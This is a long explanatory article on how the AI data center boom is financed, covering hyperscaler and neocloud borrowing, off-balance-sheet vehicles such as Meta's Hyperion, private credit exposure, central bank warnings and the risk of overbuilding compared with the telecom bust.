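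Oracle's cash flow looked better in the August quarter than in the annual figures, with a shortfall of only $5.4 billion. Its operations brought in $23.1 billion in those three months, more than 70% of the total for the whole previous year. Large advance payments from customers could explain the jump, and they might not recur.

Quartz likens Oracle to "the telecoms of old". The comparison is fair in one important respect, because Oracle needs new money from investors to finish what it has planned. Oracle is also one grade away from losing its investment-grade rating, and WorldCom defaulted within two months of losing its own.

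But Oracle still has a profitable software business, and it could still raise money from shareholders. It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026 from debt and shares, and by October it had finished gradually selling $20 billion of new shares on the stock market. Little of its old debt was about to come due. Moltzen lists $5 billion of Oracle bonds maturing in 2027, including $2.25 billion in April that carries 2.8% interest. Replacing the April bonds at 8.65% would cost Oracle about $130 million more a year, which it can afford. Its new construction is a much bigger financial risk than refinancing its old bonds.

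### A shrinking margin or ordinary borrowing

One view is that the hyperscalers are strong companies borrowing as businesses with expensive equipment usually do. Utilities and railways have long borrowed to build things that earn money over decades. In a June presentation to investors, Alphabet (2026) said it would fund its spending "in a balanced way", from operating cash, debt and new shares. Persson, the bond investor at Nuveen, said in March that the companies were being "quite prudent" on the whole, at least for now. Profits also support this view. Amazon's operating income was 61% higher in the September quarter than a year before.

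But the debt was no longer especially cheap. Even Microsoft paid 6.15% on 20-year bonds in the autumn, about twice the average rate the five had paid on their existing debt in 2025. Bryan Whalen, a bond portfolio manager whom Thoelcke quotes, said Zuckerberg did not seem to care whether Meta borrowed at 6%, 7% or 8%, so long as it got the money. If Whalen is right, higher interest rates will do little to slow the borrowing.

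Quartz takes a more worried view, calling the margin of safety wide but narrowing. Both views fit the evidence for the four stronger companies, because one is about how much they owe now and the other about how quickly that is changing. As a rough projection, suppose Amazon borrowed $35 billion every quarter for three years at 6%, and its profits did not grow. It would owe about $420 billion more, and its yearly interest would rise from about $7 billion to $32 billion. Operating income would cover that interest 3.5 times, not far above Oracle's present level, and retail profits alone would barely cover it.

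Amazon expects to do much better, with cloud revenue growing by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If so, its profits should grow too, and it would need to borrow less. If the growth did not come, Amazon could cut its spending long before three years had passed, except for spending it had already committed to by contract.

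## AI debt outside the hyperscalers' balance sheets, and who would bear the losses

The hyperscalers have made many long-term commitments, and a large part of the money they have promised does not appear among their debts. These off-balance-sheet obligations include leases on data centers that have not opened yet, contracts to buy chips and power, and guarantees of other companies' payments. They can be hard to escape. Amazon, for example, can cancel a planned data center more easily than it can get out of a 15-year lease. The companies on the other side of these deals often borrow heavily to build, and many are far weaker financially than the hyperscalers. If the boom ends badly, who bears the losses will depend a good deal on which lenders can demand payment from a hyperscaler.

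### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in northeastern Louisiana. Meta could have sold bonds and built it alone, but then the debt would have appeared on its balance sheet. It used a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns an asset and borrows against it. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, and Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter by the technology writer Ed Zitron, describe the main parts of the deal:

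1. Meta formed a joint venture in 2025 with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta owns 20% of it and the funds own 80%.
2. A financing company called Beignet raised roughly $27 billion of debt, about 90% of the project's value. Funds at the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of it.
3. Meta manages the construction and will be the main tenant. Its rent helps pay the interest and principal.
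4. The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years.
5. If Meta leaves, the site goes up for sale. If the price is below an agreed floor, Meta pays the difference.

The last promise is a residual value guarantee. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts it at $28 billion, slightly more than the original debt. If the guaranteed minimum were $25 billion and the site sold for only $10 billion, Meta would owe the $15 billion difference. The bondholders could then get their money back despite little demand for the data center, so in practice they have lent to Meta.

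Schmedders worries that Hyperion has little margin for a fall in income. He cites a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, which estimates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on its debt. If its income fell by more than about 11%, it could not make its payments. Meta's rent should not vary with how much people use AI, so the thin margin is less alarming than it would be for a data center with many small customers, but it matters more if Meta leaves.

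A company normally has to include a vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's results. Meta argued that the critical activity at Hyperion was finding tenants to replace or join Meta, and that another party was responsible for this. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the argument but flagged it as an especially difficult judgment. The argument is strange, given that the campus exists because Meta wanted it. The short lease also limits what Meta has to record, because only the rent it has committed to counts, and only once the lease begins. The guarantee stays off the balance sheet as long as Meta does not expect to pay it.

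Meta has told investors about the arrangement, and its filings put its maximum exposure at about $46 billion. That differs from Enron, the energy company that used similar vehicles to hide its debts and collapsed in 2001, though Zitron calls Meta's arrangement "a little bit Enron". Meta has a similar venture with BlackRock funds for a campus in El Paso, Texas, whose vehicle, Sopaipilla, raised about $12.5 billion. The accounting makes Meta's debt look smaller, but not by enough to change an overall assessment of its finances. Adding both vehicles' borrowing to Meta's own debt would raise it from 0.9 to about 1.3 times its yearly operating income.

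Deals like this are a bigger problem for Oracle than for Meta. Banks arranged a $38 billion loan package for Vantage Data Centers, a developer building sites for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin. DSHR's Blog (2025) points out that this debt was not on Oracle's balance sheet. The loans equal more than two years of Oracle's operating income, whereas the Hyperion debt equals less than four months of Meta's.

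### What the trillion-dollar totals count

In 2026 people quoted several enormous figures for the industry's hidden debt. They cover different companies, dates and kinds of promise.

| Amount | Whose obligations | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $662 billion | Five hyperscalers, early 2026 | Leases signed but not begun | Moody's |
| $1.65 trillion | Five hyperscalers, July 2026 | Probably leases and other commitments, for the most part | Nikkei, as quoted by Where's Your Ed At |
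| More than $1 trillion | Seven companies, June 2026 | Leases signed but not begun | Federal Reserve, as quoted by Lichtenberg |
| More than $2 trillion | The same seven | Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Federal Reserve, as quoted by Lichtenberg |

The narrowest count, from Moody's, covers leases signed by five companies. Shaping Tomorrow reports that these leases equaled 113% of the companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Oracle alone had signed $248 billion of leases by March, so it probably accounted for more than a third of the total.

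Most of the $1.65 trillion in the Nikkei figure must be leases and other commitments, because the five companies owed only around $480 billion in bonds and loans in the spring of 2026. Zitron describes the figure as outstanding debt that the companies had built up over five years, which is wrong if "debt" means bonds and loans. He also says that they have hundreds of billions more in off-balance-sheet debt, but adding this to the Nikkei figure probably counts some of the commitments twice.

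The largest figure comes from the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, the first with a section on data center borrowing. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, the Fed covered Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, plus the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. It found over $1 trillion in leases not yet begun and over $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay whether or not it takes the goods. The Fed's lease figure is higher than Moody's, presumably because companies kept signing leases in the meantime.

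The Fed warned against comparing this $3 trillion with debt, partly because the total adds up future payments without discounting them. At an interest rate of 6%, $100 billion of lease payments spread evenly over 15 years is worth about $65 billion today. It is also a maximum. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. A company that pays for those gets a building or some chips in return, although in a bust it might not need them.

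Guarantees for other companies made up about 4% of the total, or roughly $120 billion. They deserve more attention than their size suggests because they come due when another company fails. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for a campus in Ohio, could reach $105 billion as leases there begin, and Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or missed payments.

More worryingly, the Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November 16 speech that these obligations had grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Much of the growth in what the companies had promised to pay therefore did not appear on their balance sheets. Barr expected the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

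### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. CoreWeave is the best known; others include Nebius and IREN. Unlike Meta or Microsoft, they have no large older business that could cover the interest if AI revenue falls short.

CoreWeave typically puts the chips and a customer's contract into a vehicle, which borrows against both. The loan pays for chips, construction and the interest due before the data center opens. The customer's payments then cover the vehicle's running costs first and its lenders second, and CoreWeave gets whatever remains. For one $8.5 billion loan, CoreWeave pledged a contract with Meta. To fulfill that contract, CoreWeave was to rent space in North Dakota from Applied Digital and fill it with chips. The lenders therefore depend on Applied Digital to provide the space and CoreWeave to install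 the chips, as well as on Meta to pay.

Most of these loans give lenders first claim on the vehicle's assets, and Zitron says they can't immediately pursue the rest of CoreWeave. But CoreWeave has guaranteed the loans, so it would eventually have to pay if the vehicle didn't. Under a $2.6 billion loan for computing power sold to OpenAI, the vehicle stops passing cash to CoreWeave if OpenAI doesn't pay for three months, or gains the right to end its contract because CoreWeave has failed to deliver. This protects the vehicle's lenders, but CoreWeave would lose income just when it needed money for its other debts.

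Zitron put CoreWeave's debt at $30 billion in July 2026, when its latest quarterly revenue was $2.08 billion. At an interest rate of 7%, CoreWeave would owe $2.1 billion in interest a year, about a quarter of its annualized revenue, and it must also pay for power, staff and new chips. This ratio somewhat overstates the burden, because CoreWeave borrows for data centers that haven't opened yet and its revenue should rise when they do. But if they open late, the money set aside for interest could run out before that revenue arrives.

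CoreWeave also relies on very few customers. Schmedders reports that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. In those two years, the lenders will depend on customers renewing their contracts or on CoreWeave finding new customers for the older chips. Shaping Tomorrow puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, so the collateral may be worth little by then.

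Neoclouds resemble the telecom builders of 2000 more than Alphabet in several ways. They have one main business, and their specialized equipment would sell for little if many of them failed at once. Some will need to refinance their debt. Their collateral is arguably worse than the telecom builders' because AI chips don't last for decades, as fiber-optic cable does.

Neoclouds have one advantage over Global Crossing and its rivals, which built much of their cable before they had customers for it. CoreWeave borrows mainly against signed contracts, some of them with very strong companies. Nvidia has also promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, under an agreement worth $6.3 billion. That is about nine months of CoreWeave's revenue at July's rate, so it would help more with a temporary gap in demand than with the loss of Microsoft as a customer. Some customers can also cancel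 their contracts. Microsoft, for example, can end its $17.4 billion deal with Nebius if Nebius misses delivery dates, so lenders to neoclouds are exposed to construction delays as well as weak demand.

### Who holds the debt

Pension funds, insurers and mutual funds buy most hyperscaler bonds, as they did most telecom bonds. Developers and neoclouds often borrow from other lenders. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that the riskier slices of this debt are held by junk bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (investment funds that lend mainly to smaller firms). Much of the debt is private credit, meaning loans made by funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets.

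Retirement savings can be exposed to data center debt quite directly. CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec, joined Blackstone, Carlyle and others in a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave. A Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's convertible bonds in August 2026, or 1.6% of its portfolio. Zitron describes a $35 billion deal in which the investment firm Apollo financed chips for the AI company Anthropic, partly with money from annuities sold by its insurance business, Athene. The chip designer Broadcom guaranteed the payments. Athene's policyholders would be at risk only if Anthropic did not pay, Broadcom did not honor its guarantee and the loss was too large for Athene's own capital.

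As a simplified example, suppose a financing vehicle builds a $100 million data center with $10 million from its owners, a $10 million loan from a private credit fund and an $80 million loan from an insurer, which has first claim on the assets. If the tenant fails and the site sells for $60 million, the owners and the fund lose all the money they put in, and the insurer loses $20 million, a quarter of its loan.

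Now suppose the fund had $100 million of assets and had borrowed half of that from a bank. A $10 million loss cuts its equity from $50 million to $40 million. The bank loses nothing unless the fund's losses exceed its equity. But if the bank requires the fund to keep its assets at twice its equity, the fund must sell $10 million of its other loans to pay down debt. A company with no connection to AI may then find it harder to borrow.

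Whether a private credit fund would survive losses on data center debt depends on how much of its lending is concentrated there. Garima Kapoor of Elara Securities estimated that private credit held at least $200 billion of data center debt, about 8% of all its loans. If a fund with that average share lost 80 cents on every dollar it lent to data centers, it would lose 6.4% of its loan book. A fund that had borrowed little itself could survive that, but a fund that specialized in data centers would lose a larger share and might not survive.

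Estimates of banks' exposure to private credit vary widely. In May 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, counted about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds, drawn and undrawn, while commercial estimates ran from $270 billion to $500 billion. Zitron cites a Moody's figure of $1.4 trillion. That figure probably includes loans to other kinds of financial companies, because otherwise banks would have financed most of the private credit market, which the board put at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024.

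The Fed's own figure for the largest US banks, close to $1 trillion, is broader still. It includes their exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities that help finance AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total counts both a credit line to Microsoft and a construction loan to an untested developer, so it is a poor guide to likely losses.

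The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) describes a notable rise in withdrawal requests from private credit investors at certain business development companies, because of doubts about the companies' assets. Some of these companies limited withdrawals. Limits spare a fund from selling loans in a hurry, but they also keep investors from getting their money out, which may well encourage people in other funds to ask for theirs early.

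The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* suggests that US policymakers could require pension funds to sell securities whose collateral depends on data centers. Forced sales would protect pensioners from later losses, but if the funds all had to sell at once, they would push down the securities' prices. Limiting new purchases instead would avoid this.

### What the central banks concluded

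The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on July 7, found that AI companies' use of credit markets had accelerated rapidly, and warned that increasingly complex and opaque debt could add to financial risks. But it found little sign so far that AI borrowing was making it harder for other businesses or governments to raise money. The Bank also judged British banks strong enough to keep lending through a severe shock.

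The report described borrowing by investors as a greater concern. Hedge funds had significantly increased their borrowing to hold shares, and funds that use debt to multiply the daily moves in share prices had grown quickly. Brewer's article lacked this evidence of borrowing by shareholders. By November, hedge fund leverage in the United States had reached its highest level since the data began in 2013, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Forced selling could therefore worsen a fall in AI shares even if every hyperscaler paid its bondholders on time.

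On July 14, members of the British Parliament asked Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, whether the risks to financial stability had risen since January. Bailey said they had and named two reasons, the conflict in the Middle East and the danger of cyberattacks using advanced AI, but did not include AI debt. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records a disagreement about a small easing of the limits on banks' leverage. Stephen Blyth, an outside member of the Bank's policy committee, said it could lead banks to lend more to investors in the markets. Bailey supported the change but agreed that banks' leverage and investors' leverage were connected, because banks are the ultimate source of cash for everyone else.

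US officials were also fairly calm at first. In August, John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said he did not see a bubble. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reported that he was "not as worried" about leverage because the borrowers had high earnings. This is a good argument for Alphabet, but it is much weaker for CoreWeave.

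By November the Fed was paying more attention to AI debt. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds sold by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. Barr warned that opaque financing could make a sell-off worse, because investors would not know who held the risk. In the Fed's survey of 23 people in finance, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in the spring and 30% the previous fall, though many were thinking of high share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks, not just debt.

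According to the same report, US business debt was still falling slowly relative to GDP, though it remained high by historical standards. In November 2026 the United States therefore had soaring share prices without the surge in total business debt that made share booms much more dangerous in Greenwood and colleagues' data, even though AI companies were borrowing a great deal more.

### The subprime comparison

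In July 2026 Zitron argued that data center debt was the AI boom's version of the subprime mortgages that set off the 2008 crisis. He compared the neoclouds to subprime homebuyers, who could borrow far more than their incomes justified, and the vehicles to collateralized debt obligations, which bundled mortgage bonds and sold claims on them in slices. Just as mortgage defaults rose when low introductory interest rates expired, he expected data center defaults to start when buildings opened without enough paying customers. He thought that 10 or 15 defaults could cause a panic and that lenders could lose 80% or more of their money.

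On July 30, the newsletter Notes on the Crises published a rebuttal titled *No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI's "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"* (2026). It did not dispute Zitron's estimates of demand for computing, and argued that its criticisms would hold even if companies abandoned half-built data centers. Zitron saw a draft and planned a reply about how much companies outside the four biggest spenders intended to invest. The dispute is therefore mostly about finance, since both sides could accept that many data centers will fail and still disagree about whether those failures would cause anyone else to fail.

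Data center debt differs greatly from the mortgage debt of 2008. A study cited by Zitron found that 5,500 mortgage bonds appeared in CDOs more than 36,000 times, or between six and seven times each on average. Many of those appearances were side bets by investors who didn't own the bonds, so one bad bond could cause losses in several places. Zitron acknowledges that data center debt has no such network of bets, but argues that the individual loans are big enough to do the damage by themselves. A typical data center vehicle owns one project, which makes it riskier than a mixed pool of loans but much easier for a lender to examine.

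Zitron estimates that there is $500 billion to $750 billion of data center debt. Lenders would lose 80% of it only if nearly every borrower defaulted, including those with a guarantee from Meta or Google. Defaults were less widespread in the telecom bust. In Europe, where it was worst, about 40% of junk bonds defaulted in 2002. If 40% of data center debt defaulted and lenders recovered 20 cents on the dollar, they would lose 32% of the total, or $160 billion to $240 billion. That would be very bad for the funds involved, but whether it caused a crisis would depend on how much they had borrowed.

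Banks have to keep reserves against losses, contrary to Zitron's claim. Regulators require them to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and in May the Fed reported that US banks' capital was near a historic high. Zitron is closer to the truth about private credit funds, which face much lighter rules. He also says hyperscalers take "effectively no risk", which is true of some contracts with neoclouds that a hyperscaler can leave if the builder is late, but not of Hyperion, where Meta has guaranteed most of the value.

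Others see parallels with 2008 in the kinds of deals or the people making them. In *An AI Bubble Death Watch*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) notes that interest-only loans made up 23% of US mortgages in 2005, and he sees unusual financing as a sign that an industry is in trouble: "Healthy companies don't get into exotic finance". But Meta, which is very profitable, used such financing for Hyperion. Tkacik (2026), in *How the Biggest Financial Crisis Bond Villain Masterminded the AI Bubble*, traces the role of Magnetar Capital, an investment firm that put together subprime bonds before 2008, bet against them, and later lent to CoreWeave. Magnetar's history is a good reason to read its contracts carefully, but it doesn't show whether CoreWeave's customers will pay.

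The telecom bust is the closer precedent for most of this debt. Telecom borrowers also owned specialized assets, and the losses fell mainly on funds and insurers. But private credit is much larger than it was in 2002 and harder for outsiders to assess, so it's less certain that lenders could absorb such losses with as little disruption this time.

### Different deals, same customers

Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, argued in December 2026 that losses could spread without a web of side bets, or even a default. An insurer that owned Meta's bonds, some Hyperion debt, some El Paso debt and part of a loan to CoreWeave would depend to some extent on Meta for all four, though it might believe it had spread its risk. If Meta cut its spending plans, investors could mark down all four on the same day, and lenders could become reluctant to finance anything similar.

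When S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative, it also changed its outlook on the vehicles behind Meta's Hyperion and El Paso data centers. Pimco had put $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and, in April 2026, $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. By late October it had sold about half of each holding, locking in gains before new bond issues pushed prices down. The investors who bought that debt took on the risk of later losses.

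A markdown does less harm than a default, since an investor who can hold the debt until it matures still gets the interest and principal. The greater danger is to new projects. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in its 2026 annual report that disappointing returns could cause a "sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment, according to Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*. That slump would hurt chip makers, builders and power companies even if no bank was in trouble.

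Financing had already become more expensive by then. The safest data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% in November, according to *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026), though part of the increase came from a general rise in interest rates. A project with as little room as Hyperion could not absorb that difference. A $100 million loan repaid in equal installments over 20 years costs $8 million a year at 5%, and a project with $1.12 for every $1 due would have about $9 million to pay it. At 7%, the same loan costs $9.4 million a year. Borrowers who locked in the lower rate avoid the increase until they have to refinance, but a developer starting the same project in November would have needed a higher rent or a smaller loan.

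## Whether data centers are being overbuilt as fiber networks were

A data center's earnings depend on how much people will pay for AI, and guarantees and contracts determine who loses money if it earns too little. Demand was also growing for the telecom companies of the 1990s, but they laid far more cable than their customers needed, and prices collapsed. Data center owners could overbuild too, and their equipment wears out much faster than cable. In the fall of 2026, however, their customers were still short of computing power.

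### What a data center has to earn

AI debt is safe only if revenue covers three yearly costs: the wear on the equipment, the running costs, and the return that lenders and shareholders require on the money tied up. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, express this as a simple condition:

AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × invested capital

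Suppose a data center costs 100 to build and equip. Power, cooling, staff and maintenance cost 10 a year, and the cost of capital is 8%. The revenue it needs depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts.

| Useful life | Wear per year | Running costs | Cost of capital | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33.3 | 10 | 8 | 51.3 |
| 5 years | 20 | 10 | 8 | 38 |
| 20 years | 5 | 10 | 8 | 23 |

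The formula slightly overstates the revenue needed if it charges 8% on the full original cost every year, because the owner recovers part of that cost as the equipment earns money. If the owner instead recovered the cost in equal yearly payments at 8%, the revenue needed would be about 49, 35 and 20.

It is also too lenient in assuming that the data center earns the same amount every year. If newer chips push down the rent on old ones by 20% a year, a data center with a five-year life has to earn about 50 in its first year, not 35. A project that just covers its costs when it opens may therefore lose money over its life.

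Wang and Chen offer the formula as one part of a five-part method for judging whether AI is in a bubble. The other parts measure how much each company depends on AI, compare prices with estimated value, test for explosive price growth, and track hype and new share sales. They did not run these tests, but concluded from a review of other people's evidence that AI was "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", with more danger in private AI developers, barely profitable software companies and speculative data centers than in the largest public companies. This conclusion is more an informed opinion than a finding, but judging each type of company separately is reasonable because their costs and customers differ so much.

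### Chips, buildings and fiber

Much of the fiber laid during the telecom boom sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming helped fill it, according to ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). Buyers who got it cheaply out of bankruptcy could afford to wait. But a chip with a five-year life loses a fifth of its value each year it sits idle, so AI demand that arrives five years late would be useless to whoever paid for the chips.

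A glut of chips should also clear faster than a glut of fiber. If companies stopped buying chips, nearly all the ones they have now would be out of service within about five years, and prices could recover well before then. Lenders would probably lose more on each failed project than they would if the equipment lasted longer, but the construction slump might be shorter than the one in telecoms.

How long AI chips last is disputed. *Circular Financing* (Tunguz, 2025) shows that before 2020 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta spread the cost of their servers over about three years. By 2024 and 2025 they used five to six years. Amazon went up to six in 2024 and back to five in 2025. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave assumes six years and Nebius four. By Wang and Chen's formula, the same equipment would need to earn 34.7 a year on CoreWeave's assumption and 43 on Nebius's. Assuming a longer life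 raises reported profit, whether or not the chips last that long.

Tunguz cites an unnamed Google engineer who estimated that heavily used AI chips last one to two years, or three at most. He also cites a 9% annual failure rate for the chips Meta used to train Llama 3. At that rate, more than 60% of the chips would still work after five years, which does not fit well with the engineer's estimate. Most chips will probably become uneconomic before they break, once newer ones can do the same work with less electricity. ComSoc reports that analysts expect most AI processors to be useful for three to five years.

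The buildings and power connections last much longer, so only part of a data center is a short-lived asset. Short-lived assets have grown from half of Microsoft's capital spending to about three-quarters. If those assets last five years and the rest lasts 20, this shift raises the revenue needed on each 100 spent from 30.5 to about 34.

After a crash, a buyer would want the long-lived parts of a data center. A working grid connection may well be worth more by then than the chips it powers. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply while the original investors took huge losses.

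### Unused fiber and pre-sold data centers

The usual argument that AI is different compares how much of the infrastructure's capacity is used or committed. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* reports figures from the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. At the peak of the dot-com bubble, telecom companies were using less than 3% of their fiber capacity. Redpoint says customers have committed to more than 90% of the capacity of new data centers before construction starts.

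Estimates of fiber use depend on what counts as capacity. Tunguz puts the use of fiber networks at less than 0.002%, which is less than a thousandth of Redpoint's 3%. But he pairs this with a potential 60,000-fold increase in speed, and one 60,000th is about 0.0017%, so he seems to be comparing traffic with the most the fiber could ever carry. By that measure, even a busy cable would appear almost unused. Redpoint's 3% is a more plausible measure of overbuilding.

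A bigger problem is that Redpoint compares the use of finished networks with promises to use unfinished data centers. The 3% figure for fiber would be better compared with the share of installed AI chips in use.

Prices give some indirect evidence on whether data centers are being overbuilt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a stock market filing that computing power bought on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than power bought on multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In a glut, owners of idle chips would offer short-term discounts, much as the telecom companies cut prices to fill their cables. So computing power was scarce in the September quarter of 2026, which is good evidence against a glut at that point but little evidence about 2028, when many more data centers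 should be open.

Data centers are also harder to overbuild than fiber. A company that was already digging a trench could add more strands cheaply, but every new data center needs its own large supply of electricity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that at least 47 large projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned US data centers credible.

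Delays make a glut less likely, but they can also exaggerate demand. Wang and Chen point out that chip customers may order twice what they need during a shortage and cancel when supply improves. If customers do the same with data center space, some of the demand behind Redpoint's 90% will disappear just as the new buildings open.

### Who made the commitments

Some of these promises come from only a few customers, as Parekh's examples show. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, had $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. SB Energy had not finished any data centers and needed $174 billion to build what it had promised. At Nscale, another developer, Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of contracts. Anthropic could cancel its $45 billion deal if a large project in West Virginia ran late.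 Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, against nearly 500,000 planned.

Even firm customer commitments may be too short. CoreWeave's data center leases run for 15 years or more and, like one of its loans, outlast its customers' contracts. A data center can therefore open with all of its space taken and still depend on unknown customers for most of its life.

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year for computing power, ComSoc reports, when it expected only $13 billion of revenue that year. City AM put OpenAI's recurring revenue at more than $20 billion a year in 2026. OpenAI must therefore keep growing very quickly, or keep raising money, to pay Oracle alone.

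Anthropic's filing, as Nolan reports it, shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company's operating loss was $567 million, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, so its everyday business was close to breaking even. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was a charge of this kind.

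Its commitments are a much greater strain. Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) sets out when the money is due:

- $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.
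- About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, presumably including that first $69.8 billion. The remaining $378 billion or so would average about $116 billion a year.
- Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay the first year's commitments twice. Later commitments average $116 billion a year. To cover them, with nothing left for staff or other expenses, its revenue would have to be about 70% higher than in the third quarter. Two more quarters of growth at the latest rate, 47%, would be more than enough. But growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before, and competition was already affecting prices. Contract discounts and price cuts on new models reduced the increase in revenue between the two quarters by about $600 million.

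Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it leaves the capacity unused. But about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total comes from arrangements that have termination rights or conditions still to be met. These terms shift risk from Anthropic to its suppliers, so a lender that treats the full total as certain income for data centers is overestimating that income.

### Revenue and spending across the industry

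Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending of about $735 billion a year, at the midpoint of the range. If all of it went on AI equipment that lasted five years, and other costs were as in the example above, the companies would need about $280 billion a year in revenue, under the formula, to cover one year's spending. After five years at that rate, they would need about $1.4 trillion a year.

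This is only a rough guide, because part of the spending is for ordinary cloud services and some of the assets will last 20 years. But it is in the same range as a Bain & Company estimate, quoted by ComSoc, that AI will need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030. Morgan Stanley put revenue from AI products at about $45 billion in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion. Revenue was growing very fast but was still far below the level Bain said AI would need.

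Nvidia reported the industry's largest revenue, $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, including $107.6 billion from data centers. This comparison should exclude that figure because it is mostly the builders' own spending, which is part of the cost that AI customers must eventually cover. Adding Anthropic's revenue to that of its cloud suppliers would also count some money twice, because Anthropic spends much of what it earns on computing.

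Some of the return on AI will never appear as AI revenue. When Meta uses its chips to choose which advertisements to show, the benefit appears in advertising sales. This narrows the gap between AI spending and revenue for Meta and Google, but not for neoclouds, which earn money only by renting out computing capacity.

### Meta's spare capacity

On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell computing power it did not need. Brewer cited the plan as evidence in his article ten days later. Meta was considering either selling access to AI models running on its own machines, as Amazon does, or renting out the raw computing power, as CoreWeave does, according to *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026). The plans were at an early stage and could change.

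The discouraging reading is that Meta had bought too much computing power. It had spent two years acquiring all it could, and its own AI models had struggled. A company with plenty of uses for its chips would have no reason to start a business competing with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Meta may instead have found a new source of income. Until then it had earned money from its chips mainly through advertising. If outside customers would pay a good price for computing power, Meta's surplus would relieve a shortage elsewhere. SpaceX had already rented computing power to Anthropic and Google.

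Investors seem to have believed both. *Meta拟出售云算力，引发AI算力过剩担忧* (郑, 2026) reports that Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day, while CoreWeave fell 13.9% and Nebius 17%. The memory makers Micron and SanDisk lost more than 10%, though Nvidia fell only 1.25%. *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026) attributes the neoclouds' fall to fears that Meta would buy less from them and also compete with them. *Meta's alleged turn from AI buyer to seller raises new questions* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a similar debate over whether the plan was mainly a way to earn something from heavy spending or the start of a larger change in competition.

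Meta's own contracts make it less likely that the company simply had too much computing power. In March it agreed to buy $27 billion of computing power from Nebius over five years, and in April it added about $21 billion to an earlier $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave. Either Meta's needs changed abruptly within three months, or it expected a temporary surplus until its own demand caught up. The second seems more likely, because Meta was still planning heavy capital spending for 2026.

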